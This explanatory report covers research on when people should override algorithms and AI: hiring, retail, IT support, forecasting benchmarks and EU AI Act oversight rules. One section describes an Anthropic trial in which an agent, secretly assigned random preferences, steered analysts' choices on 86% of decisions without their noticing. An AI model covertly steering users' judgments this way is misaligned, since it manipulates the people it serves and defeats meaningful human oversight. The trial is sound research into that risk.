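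Recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation above average, their hires stayed about 6% less time than hires made by colleagues at the same location with similar applicants. The test also helped less where exceptions were common. It lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

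Recruiters who made more exceptions made worse hires. If they had mainly been acting on good private information, such as an impressive interview, their hires would have been better. Hoffman and colleagues therefore conclude that many exceptions came from bias or mistakes. A recruiter may favour people with similar interests, for example, or put too much faith in their own reading of an interview. The records don't show which of these was more common.

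Hiring has its own selective labels problem, because nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. But firms hired some passed-over applicants in a later month, which allowed a partial check. Green applicants whom recruiters had passed over for yellow ones stayed 4% longer than those yellow applicants, a difference that could be due to chance. When recruiters had chosen red applicants instead, the green applicants they passed over stayed about 14% longer than the red ones, and the yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer.

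Recruiters could also have been choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. Six of the firms recorded output per hour for some of their workers, and by that measure, the people hired by recruiters who often overrode the forecasts were no more productive.

The study's biggest weakness is that its data show hires but not job offers. If every green applicant turns down a job, hiring a yellow applicant looks like an exception. The results were similar when the researchers kept only cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes declined offers a less likely explanation. The study also compares frequent overriders with infrequent ones, so it doesn't rule out that a few recruiters overrode often and well.

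### Products with a short sales history

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car spare-parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven tool. Overrides reduced profits overall but increased them for products whose sales were still growing.

Merchants' private information should matter most for new, growing products, because there are few past sales to base a forecast on and a merchant may know why demand is rising. For an established product, years of sales data already reflect much of what the merchant knows. A retailer could therefore let merchants override forecasts only for growing products, without having to decide which merchants have the best judgment.

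Not all overrides reflect private information, though. The Spanish business school IESE (2023) describes research by Anna Sáez de Tejada Cuenca and Felipe Caro on seven clearance sales at the clothing chain Zara. Managers could reject an algorithm's price recommendations, and did so more often when they were overloaded with work and would have had less time to think of something the algorithm had missed. Clearer feedback about revenue made managers follow the recommendations more, especially the managers who had overridden them most.

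### Experience in an IT department

*Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* (Allen and Choudhury, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence on experience. It studied 153 IT support workers with 0 to 15 years of experience at a large Indian technology company. The workers resolved "tickets", requests for help with problems such as a forgotten password or a faulty server.

The company had more than 7,000 sets of instructions for recurring problems, and finding the right one could take half an hour. A new tool compared the text of each ticket with these instructions and listed the most likely matches. The worker chose one and checked details such as the server address, and then the tool carried out the instructions. Its top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but the workers didn't know this.

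Each worker had four hours to resolve eight tickets. These were usually four problems that each appeared twice with small changes, once to solve by hand and once with the tool, in random order. Overall, workers resolved 70% of tickets with the tool and 68% by hand, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tool's effect varied widely with experience. The table shows how many percentage points the tool added to the share of tickets resolved.

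| Years of IT experience | All tickets | Only tickets the worker had not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | −21 | −29 |
| 4–6 | +16 | −1 |
| 7–9 | +20 | +21 |
| 10 or more | −5 | +5 |

Allen and Choudhury attribute this pattern to two opposing effects of experience. Workers get much better at judging the tool's suggestions in their first years on the job, but improve less after that, while their aversion to its advice grows. They therefore gain most from the tool when they have learned enough to use it but are not yet very reluctant to.

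The least and most experienced workers both rejected many correct suggestions, apparently for different reasons. Beginners tended to give up on hard tickets. Judging by colleagues' times, the tickets they left unresolved would have taken about nine minutes longer than those they attempted. The most experienced workers left both easy and hard tickets unresolved. When workers attempted a ticket with the tool, more experienced workers succeeded more often, which suggests that the most experienced had the skill to use it.

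In interviews, veterans said they understood how the company's systems were connected and would be held responsible for any damage. "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook," said one with 13 years of experience. A wrong fix could take down an important server, and the tool showed only a short label for each solution. They may have been as wary of letting software act unseen as they were of its advice, and the experiment can't separate the two.

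Taken together, the workers rejected a correct top suggestion on 14.2% of tickets and a wrong one on 3.6%. Their override precision, the share of rejections that were right, was therefore only about one in five. They ended up with the right instructions for 80% of tickets, but would have had them for 90% if they had always chosen the top suggestion.

This probably exaggerates how much harm caution does in normal work. Most of the wrongly rejected suggestions were on tickets that workers set aside to resolve by hand later, which the experiment counted as failures. In an ordinary week, somebody would presumably have fixed those problems, so the company would have lost time but its staff would still have been helped.

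The advantage of moderate experience is also less certain than the overall pattern suggests. The gain for workers with four to six years of experience disappears when the analysis includes only unseen tickets, and the group with seven to nine years contained just 26 people. Experience was not randomly assigned, and the company gave harder tickets to more senior staff, although the pattern also appeared within the middle rank alone. The evidence best supports the conclusion that beginners did worse with this tool and that workers with ten years of experience did not clearly benefit from it. Among radiologists, too, years of experience did not predict who gained from AI.

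### Why novices gain from generative AI

Other research has found that beginners gain the most from AI. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents, some of whom received suggested replies from a language model during chats. Agents with the suggestions resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. The gain was 34% for beginners and less skilled workers, and close to zero for the most experienced.

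Beginners can check the AI's advice more easily in customer support than in the IT task. A support agent can read a suggested reply, edit it and see how the customer responds. The IT workers saw a label such as "Start AWS Cluster" and had to decide whether to run a procedure whose steps they couldn't see. A beginner who didn't know what the label meant had little information on which to base that decision.

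Novices could also learn better ways of handling problems from the customer support model's suggestions, because these drew on skilled agents' conversations. The IT tool hid the steps it took, and workers who had used it on a ticket were no better at resolving the same ticket by hand.

Neither result shows that novices are good overseers, since people who benefit from good suggestions may still miss bad ones. An employer might reasonably give AI help to novices first and still want someone more experienced to approve decisions that are hard to reverse.

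### Averaging at a constant weight

People with useful private information can still combine it badly with a forecast. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) found that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using roughly the same weight every time. This "naïve advice weighting" makes people follow the algorithm too closely when they know something important that it doesn't take into account, and not closely enough when they don't.

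Suppose a shop manager has to predict sales of two products. The algorithm predicts 100 for each. The manager knows that a local promotion will add 40 sales of the first product but has no special information about the second. The manager also underestimates ordinary demand by 20 for each product, so predicts 120 and 80.

| | Product with a promotion | Ordinary product |
|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 140 | 100 |
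| Algorithm's prediction | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own prediction | 120 | 80 |
| Average of the two predictions | 110 | 90 |
| Algorithm's prediction plus the promotion | 140 | 100 |

Averaging the two predictions gives errors of 30 and 10. A different constant weight wouldn't change the total of 40, because giving the manager's prediction more weight reduces the first error by as much as it increases the second. The manager would do better to rely on their own prediction for the first product and the algorithm's for the second, which leaves a total error of 20. They would do best to start from the algorithm's prediction and add only the effect of the promotion.

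In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's at a constant weight increased people's errors by 20–61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them. This reduced errors by 25%, presumably because participants could tell which of their own facts the algorithm didn't have.

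A third experiment tested the approach in the last row of the table. The researchers steered participants away from averaging and towards using their private information alone to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. Errors fell by 34%.

A company can also build this approach into its software. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking employees how much the algorithm should change its forecast because of information it lacks, and using the answer as an input. In the example, the manager would answer 40 and 0. If the company asked for a full prediction instead, the answer would include the manager's mistake about ordinary demand as well as the useful information about the promotion.

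Both remedies depend on people recognizing what counts as private information, which was also hard for the radiologists who double-counted evidence. A recruiter who believes that a shared hobby predicts a good worker would report it as something the test had missed. A company would still need to check whether the adjustments had improved its forecasts.

### An opaque algorithm at Tapestry

Knowing which facts an algorithm uses may help people, but an experiment at Tapestry, a New York company that owns several fashion and lifestyle brands, found that seeing how an algorithm works did not help more. Staff decided how many of each product to send to each shop, with recommendations from one of two algorithms. The two performed about equally well, but only one let staff see how it reached its recommendations.

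*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports that when staff felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque algorithm and made better decisions with it.

DeStefano and colleagues then interviewed 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. They concluded that staff who could follow the algorithm's reasoning overestimated their understanding of the business and rejected good recommendations after finding supposed faults in them. The researchers call this "overconfident troubleshooting". Staff couldn't check the opaque algorithm's reasoning for faults. They also seem to have trusted it partly because respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it.

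These findings are consistent with the benefit of telling people which facts an algorithm uses. A manager who sees a list of inputs can tell that the algorithm doesn't account for a promotion. But explaining how the algorithm weighs past sales lets the manager dispute the weighting even when they have no information to add.

But greater acceptance helped at Tapestry because the recommendations were good. The experiment doesn't show what staff would have done if the opaque algorithm had started to fail. Colleagues' approval of a system during testing would do little to protect against a fault that appeared later.

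### Rare, fatal and slow errors

The evidence from companies applies best to decisions that people make often and can check soon afterwards. Suppose an employer wants to know whether an employee's overrides are right more than half the time. If 60% of them are right, the employer would need about 200 overrides to have an 80% chance of a result that is statistically significant by the usual standard. A merchant who makes ten overrides a week would reach that number in five months. A doctor who overrides an AI once a fortnight would need almost eight years, and the hospital would probably have replaced the AI by then.

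A company can also measure average results accurately and still miss rare disasters. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions pricing software that listed a textbook for $23 million, and another failure that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Suppose a manager's overrides lose £1 on each of 10,000 ordinary decisions but prevent one loss of £100,000. The overrides save £90,000 overall, but a trial that didn't include the one potential disaster would show only that they lose money.

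In a hospital or a police force, a disaster may mean that someone dies, so there is a stronger case for keeping a person who can intervene. But a failing medical AI, as in the heart-sound experiment, can be much harder to spot than a price of £0.01, which anyone can see is wrong.

Slow outcomes also remove the feedback that changed managers' behaviour at Zara. A manager can see revenue soon after a sale, but a radiologist may not hear about a missed cancer for years. A hospital therefore can't assume that its staff will learn on the job when to override forecasts.

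The hiring results may not hold outside low-skilled work. Hoffman and colleagues note that private information may be worth more in complex jobs, and that their recruiters generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to discover their mistakes. A surgeon choosing a colleague for their own team would have more relevant knowledge and more reason to learn from a bad choice. The tendency to average two opinions at a constant weight probably applies more widely, since it doesn't depend on what people are predicting.

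## Analysts and officials using AI that forecasts as well as top humans

A retailer can judge within months whether it was right to override a forecast, but a government that imposes sanctions or closes an embassy may wait years for the outcome and never face the same decision again. Until recently, officials could assume that the best forecasts of wars, elections and economic shocks came from people. By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast such events about as accurately as the best humans on the kinds of questions researchers know how to score. This weakens the usual reason for giving a person the final say, which is that the person knows better.

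The best human forecasters are called superforecasters. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political and economic predictions in the 1980s and found that they were barely better than guesses. Tetlock later identified a small group who did much better. Harvard Kennedy School (2026) attributes their accuracy to habits such as updating their beliefs and committing to specific numbers, rather than to inside knowledge.

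### The Brier score

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$B = (p - o)^2.$$

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a ceasefire will last until June. If it lasts, the score is $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$. If it collapses, the score is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. (The version in the experiment with national security professionals counted "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every score.)

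Forecasters do best by stating what they believe. If the ceasefire really has an 80% chance of lasting, a forecast of 80% will score 0.16 on average, while a forecast of 100% will score a worse 0.20, because the one failure in five adds a full point.

ForecastBench, the best-known test of AI forecasting, now reports a Brier Index, which is $100(1-\sqrt{B})$, where $B$ is the Brier score. A forecaster who always guesses 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. Harford explains that a forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that then happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't.

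### Where AI forecasters stand

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes an AI forecaster as usually a general language model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Two weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, largely agreed that AI superforecasters had arrived. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced in July 2026 that the gap was closing. "Parity" here means that the scores are statistically indistinguishable. By the time of Harford's column, the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best specialised AI 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61.

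AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest on a public forecasting platform. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer round, including first. In September, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported the first AI win in a seasonal Cup. De Neufville, who works with a company that enters an AI, says such results are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

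Metaculus runs a stricter test called FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie.

| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
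| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the latest season was close to zero and could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.935$). The p-value implies a margin of error of about six points in each direction, so either side could be modestly better, but a gap as large as the 20 points of 2025 is very unlikely.

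The result applies only to the best AI systems. A team of all 274 entrants trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI. An agency buying an AI forecaster therefore needs to see that system's own track record.

### Objections to the parity claim

The most detailed objections come from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer. Its *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from a single point in time. Superforecasters answered one set of ForecastBench questions in mid-2024, whereas the AI systems answer new ones, and the institute adjusts statistically for question difficulty. The institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time and says it is collecting new human forecasts.

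The snapshot may also overstate how well the AI compares with superforecasters. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the superforecasters had to answer many questions quickly, without working in teams, and about eight answered each question. Good Judgment would normally use at least 16, who could discuss the question and update their answers.

FutureEval partly answers this objection, because its professionals and AI systems compete in the same season and the result is still close to a tie. Few officials can call on 16 superforecasters anyway. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. For most decisions, the realistic alternative to an AI forecast is an official's own guess.

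Good Judgment also argues that ForecastBench's choice of questions favours machines. According to Epoch AI, half of the overall score comes from questions that software generates from databases of conflict deaths, economic statistics and share prices. These databases contain long histories to extrapolate from, and many of the questions resolved so far had short deadlines. The other half comes from questions on prediction markets, where people bet on events. In April 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, or Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059.

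That lead has since shrunk or disappeared. In July, the institute reported that an AI had ranked above superforecasters on market questions for the first time, according to Dominus (2026). However, ForecastBench can give AI systems the current market price, and some copy it. Good Judgment cites the institute's finding that an earlier model, GPT-4.5, submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus tested the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard and found that none had beaten the price they received, after correcting for the number of tests. An AI called Cassi and the superforecasters came closest.

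If a market already covers an official's question, the official can read the price without an AI. An AI forecaster would be most useful on questions that no market covers, and a score that depends on copying market prices is little evidence of how well the AI would forecast those questions.

Average scores are also a poor measure of skill at forecasting rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of a coup is 3%. A forecaster who says 3% will have an average Brier score of 0.0291, and one who says 1% will have 0.0295, a difference too small to detect with any realistic benchmark. Yet if evacuating staff is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 2%, the two forecasts lead to opposite decisions. Parity with superforecasters on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence about the forecasts that matter most to a foreign ministry. Superforecasters' own record has the same limitation, so ministries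 should be cautious about both.

Good scores on other topics have also been a poor guide to how well forecasters predict AI progress. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the year ended, and AI then solved one. Because the human and AI forecasters made the same mistake, letting a superforecaster override the AI would not have helped.

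### Forecasting what a decision would do

Officials mostly want to know what will happen if they act. A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another occurs. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and think AI systems are still behind the best superforecasters. A new benchmark is due within months.

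Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose severe and mild crises are equally common, and governments impose sanctions in 80% of the severe ones and 20% of the mild ones. In both kinds of crisis, sanctions cut the risk of war by a fifth.

| | Severe crisis | Mild crisis | All crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of war with sanctions | 40% | 8% | 34% |
| Risk of war without sanctions | 50% | 10% | 18% |

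Governments use sanctions mainly in dangerous crises, which makes the sanctions themselves appear dangerous. An official who asks an AI only how likely war is "if we impose sanctions" will get an answer of 34%, compared with 18% without sanctions, and may conclude that sanctions cause wars. The official needs a causal forecast, which compares the same crisis with and without sanctions.

An AI could approximate one by making separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances, which would exhaust a human team. But nobody can check the answer against history, because each crisis happens only once. The institute plans to test AI systems on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. Until such tests succeed, an official has good reason to trust an AI's forecast of an election more than its forecast of what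 a policy would achieve.

### Whether people still add accuracy

The best-known experiment on people forecasting with AI help used much weaker AI than today's. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. Some got an assistant instructed to reason like a superforecaster, and others got one instructed to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened before. A control group got an older model that offered no forecasts.

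Both advanced assistants improved accuracy by between 24% and 28% compared with the control group. One unusual question strongly influenced this result, and without it the gain was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one. The data did not consistently show that weaker forecasters gained more.

That experiment shows that AI can help people. An agency with access to the best AI in 2026 has to ask the reverse, whether people can help the AI. As an algorithm becomes more accurate, the room for useful overrides shrinks, but choosing between two forecasts isn't the only way to use them. If a person's forecast is $h$ and the AI's is $a$, their average has a Brier score of

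$$\left(\frac{h+a}{2}-o\right)^2 = \frac{(h-o)^2+(a-o)^2}{2} - \frac{(h-a)^2}{4}.$$

The average of two forecasts has a lower (better) Brier score than the midpoint of their separate scores, by a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. Suppose a person and an AI both have Brier scores of 0.10, and their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points. Averaging the forecasts would lower the score to 0.09, while replacing the AI's forecast with the person's every time would leave it at 0.10. A person who is only as accurate as the AI can therefore improve accuracy by contributing to an average, even if their overrides don't. In this example, averaging would still help if the person's score were slightly worse, at 0.11.

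Averaging the person's forecast with the AI's improves accuracy only when the two disagree. The gain disappears if the person looks at the AI's answer first and adopts it. De Neufville reports that top human forecasters already use AI for research, which could reduce disagreement. A fixed average is also not ideal when the person knows a specific fact that the AI lacks, as the demand-forecasting experiments showed.

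Some newer evidence suggests that superforecasters have something to add. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) estimates how much combining a forecaster's prediction with the market price improves on the price alone. Leading language models added almost nothing across 25 ForecastBench rounds, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much. But the superforecaster figure comes from a single round, and the models were general-purpose, not the specialised systems that match top human forecasters. A direct test would be to have professionals revise the best AI's forecasts and compare the results with the AI's unrevised forecasts.

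### Fifty analysts and an agent with a random preference

Besides forecasting, an analyst's work includes deciding what to measure, which comparison is fair and what to recommend. In October 2026, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* reported a randomized trial of whether experts still make these choices when they work with an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks.

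The full paper, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes 50 professionals with experience in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for its members, and its board wanted to know whether to extend it to every farm or close it. The board's threshold was a productivity gain of about 3–4%, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

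The analysts had to make five decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces them.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare changes over time |
| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only |
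| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | Close the service | Extend it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. None of the analysts knew about the coin flips or guessed that they had happened.

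On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. The agent's side was random, so they would have agreed with it 50% of the time if it had no influence on them, however strong their own views were. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent argued for it than when it argued against it.

The agent's stance on the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance ($p = 0.069$). But whoever steers the earlier choices can still strongly influence the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the first four decisions alone predicted 82% of recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

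KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Forming an opinion first seems to have protected analysts somewhat from the agent's influence, though those who spoke up early may simply have had firmer views.

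IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. With only 50 participants, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Nearly a third of participants had worked in analysis for two years or less, and all were new to farming, so agricultural specialists might have resisted the agent more.

### What the analysts said about their choices

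Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Those who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident as the rest.

The coin flips make these accounts troubling. Most of the analysts would apparently have been just as convinced by the opposite case, so their reasons, however sound, do not explain why they chose one option over the other. Repeating a good argument isn't a sign of poor judgment, because people naturally use arguments they find convincing.

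People were swayed by numbers without admitting it long before AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers altered the listed prices of houses. Experienced estate agents' valuations followed the altered prices as closely as students' did, but the students admitted the influence and the agents largely denied it. Asking experts how much they relied on an AI is therefore a poor way to find out.

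The trial was limited to one task with invented data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun. They also told the agent to take sides, and an agent without that instruction might do so less forcefully. But even without the instruction, the agent favored certain options, choosing the same five in 91% of runs.

Banning the agent would not have been an obvious improvement either. According to IT之家, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious errors in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The agent improved the parts of the work that have right answers, but it also largely decided matters of judgment.

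### Why nobody can score over-reliance without a right answer

Research on reliance usually assumes that each decision has a true answer, as Herdagdelen and colleagues point out. If yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost are both defensible measures, there is no such answer. An analyst who accepts the agent's choice has not over-relied on it, and one who rejects it has not corrected an error. Override precision is also undefined, because no override counts as right.

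The trial instead measured influence, meaning how much the agent's preference changed the analyst's choice. Influence can be harmless, as when an analyst with no view on how to weight farms accepts a reasonable suggestion. It does harm when the choice should reflect the client's priorities. A cooperative short of land would care about yield per hectare, and one short of money would care about yield per unit of cost, but a preference set by a coin flip reflects neither.

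Influence also matters when many people use the same agent. If ten teams make their own choices and reach the same conclusion, their agreement is evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on those choices. But if all ten accept one agent's defaults, they may agree only because they ran the same analysis, which the researchers warn could create a false consensus.

An organization can test whether a recommendation depends on disputed choices in the analysis without knowing which choices are correct. Four choices with two options each give 16 versions of the analysis, and an agent can run them all with little effort. If 15 versions put the benefit above the board's threshold, the disputed choices hardly matter. If eight do, the board should know that the recommendation depends on those choices, and should make them itself.

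In government, someone must similarly decide whether a sanctions policy succeeds when exports fall, when a government changes course or when a war ends. An AI may forecast each of these outcomes very well without settling which one the minister should care about. Good Judgment reports that AI systems in its trials also wrote ambiguous questions and missed the political context that made a question useful.

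### How governments use forecasts, and why officials ignore them

Intelligence agencies have long given leaders forecasts in words. In 1951, a US estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". The CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked the colleagues who had approved it what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. US intelligence rules now define such words as ranges of probability. For example, "likely" means a 55–80% chance.

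Governments have also experimented with scored forecasts. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency funded a forecasting tournament, which Tetlock's team won with the help of its superforecasters. Britain's government has run an internal forecasting platform for officials since 2020. These projects showed that careful scoring can identify good forecasters, but they did not make numerical forecasts a routine part of high-level decisions.

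Tetlock blames incentives for some of this. Prominent experts who give a number risk being proved wrong, which they can avoid by speaking of "a distinct possibility." "The best they can do is tie," Tetlock told the Harvard Kennedy School conference. Officials may have similar reasons to avoid a forecast, since a recorded 30% chance of disaster is awkward for anyone who then did nothing. AI doesn't remove this motive, but it makes numbers so easy to get that avoiding them will be harder to excuse.

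Officials sometimes have better reasons to ignore forecasts. De Neufville argues that a single probability is hard to act on because a decision-maker also needs to know why an event is likely and what would make it less so. Officials also lose nothing by ignoring accurate forecasts that don't bear on their decisions, and Ezra Karger, who leads ForecastBench, says researchers too often start from the academic literature rather than from the questions policymakers care about.

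Officials may also prefer their own judgment, like the security professionals who gave little weight to advice from people or algorithms. That preference is harder to defend now that the AI has a public forecasting record and most officials don't.

Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, told the same conference that forecasts should inform a decision but that she wanted "meaningful human judgment and human responsibility" before anyone carried it out. That division makes sense when the official is deciding how much risk to accept, since no forecast settles that. But the analysts in Anthropic's trial also had formal responsibility, and the agent still made most of their choices, so the person who answers for a decision may not be the one who made it.

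### What officials learn by forecasting

Harford gives a reason to keep people involved in forecasting even if they add no accuracy. Experts and decision-makers learn from a good planning exercise because they think through together what might happen. Someone who receives only the final number misses that learning, much as a student who has an AI write an essay misses the practice of drafting it. He cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised.

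That finding supports the idea that forecasting changes how people think, but it doesn't show that officials who forecast make better decisions afterward, and forecasting takes time they could spend on other work. De Neufville, on the other side, argues that convening human forecasters is often too slow and expensive, whereas an AI can answer an official's follow-up questions and explore dozens of alternatives in an afternoon. An official who questions an AI this way may learn more than one who attends a badly run meeting.

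Anthropic's trial suggests that such conversations can also make people think they have worked something out when they haven't. After an hour with the agent, the analysts could repeat arguments for one option, but few had compared them with the case for the other. An official could guard against this by writing down a probability and the main reasons for it before consulting the AI, then asking it for the best case against them.

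## Laws that require a competent human overseer

The analysts who followed Anthropic's agent would probably have satisfied a law that requires a competent human overseer. They had relevant experience, and they could reject anything the agent proposed. The main law of this kind is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, medicine and public administration. The Act describes the kind of person an organization must appoint as overseer, but not how to establish that a particular person qualifies.

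### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR, explains that providers build the tools for oversight and deployers choose the people who oversee the system.

Article 14 covers the provider's side. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

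- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case
- stop the system safely.

The rule on automation bias requires only that overseers be aware of it, which may change little. Warning the Danish family doctors about double counting, for example, hardly helped. The article also mentions only over-reliance. The radiologists in the knee-scan study mostly relied too little on the AI, and a warning about automation bias could make that worse.

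*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers as asymmetric. Providers must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, while the Act's main article on deployers does not mention it. Yet deployers decide how many cases each overseer handles and what happens to people who disagree with the system.

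According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not define these terms. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is too short to judge many overrides, since a missed cancer may not be found until the next screening round. The logs may also record the system's recommendation but not the overseer's decision.

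Under Article 14, the deployer of a remote biometric identification system, such as software that matches a face on a street camera to a name, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 30% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept a false match only 9% of the time, but at least one will reject a true match 19% of the time. The rule therefore prevents many wrongful actions but also loses some correct matches. It helps much less if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

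EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. In these settings, a false match can lead to someone losing their freedom.

### When the rules apply

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

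| Type of high-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Standalone systems, such as hiring tools | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that predate these deadlines | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| Other systems that predate these deadlines | Only if the design changes significantly |

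A company could therefore keep using a hiring tool launched before December 2027 without meeting either article, if the tool's design stays much the same. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for products such as medical devices if existing product law protects people equally well. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so a hospital would still have to appoint competent overseers.

A weaker duty, covering staff's "AI literacy", already applies. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it took effect in February 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. Organizations originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since the July amendments, they have only had to take measures to support this knowledge, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level.

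### Two narrower laws

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example when the person has explicitly consented.

An organization can avoid this rule by putting a person at the end of an automated process. Official guidance tries to prevent this by requiring more than a "token gesture" from that person, who must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

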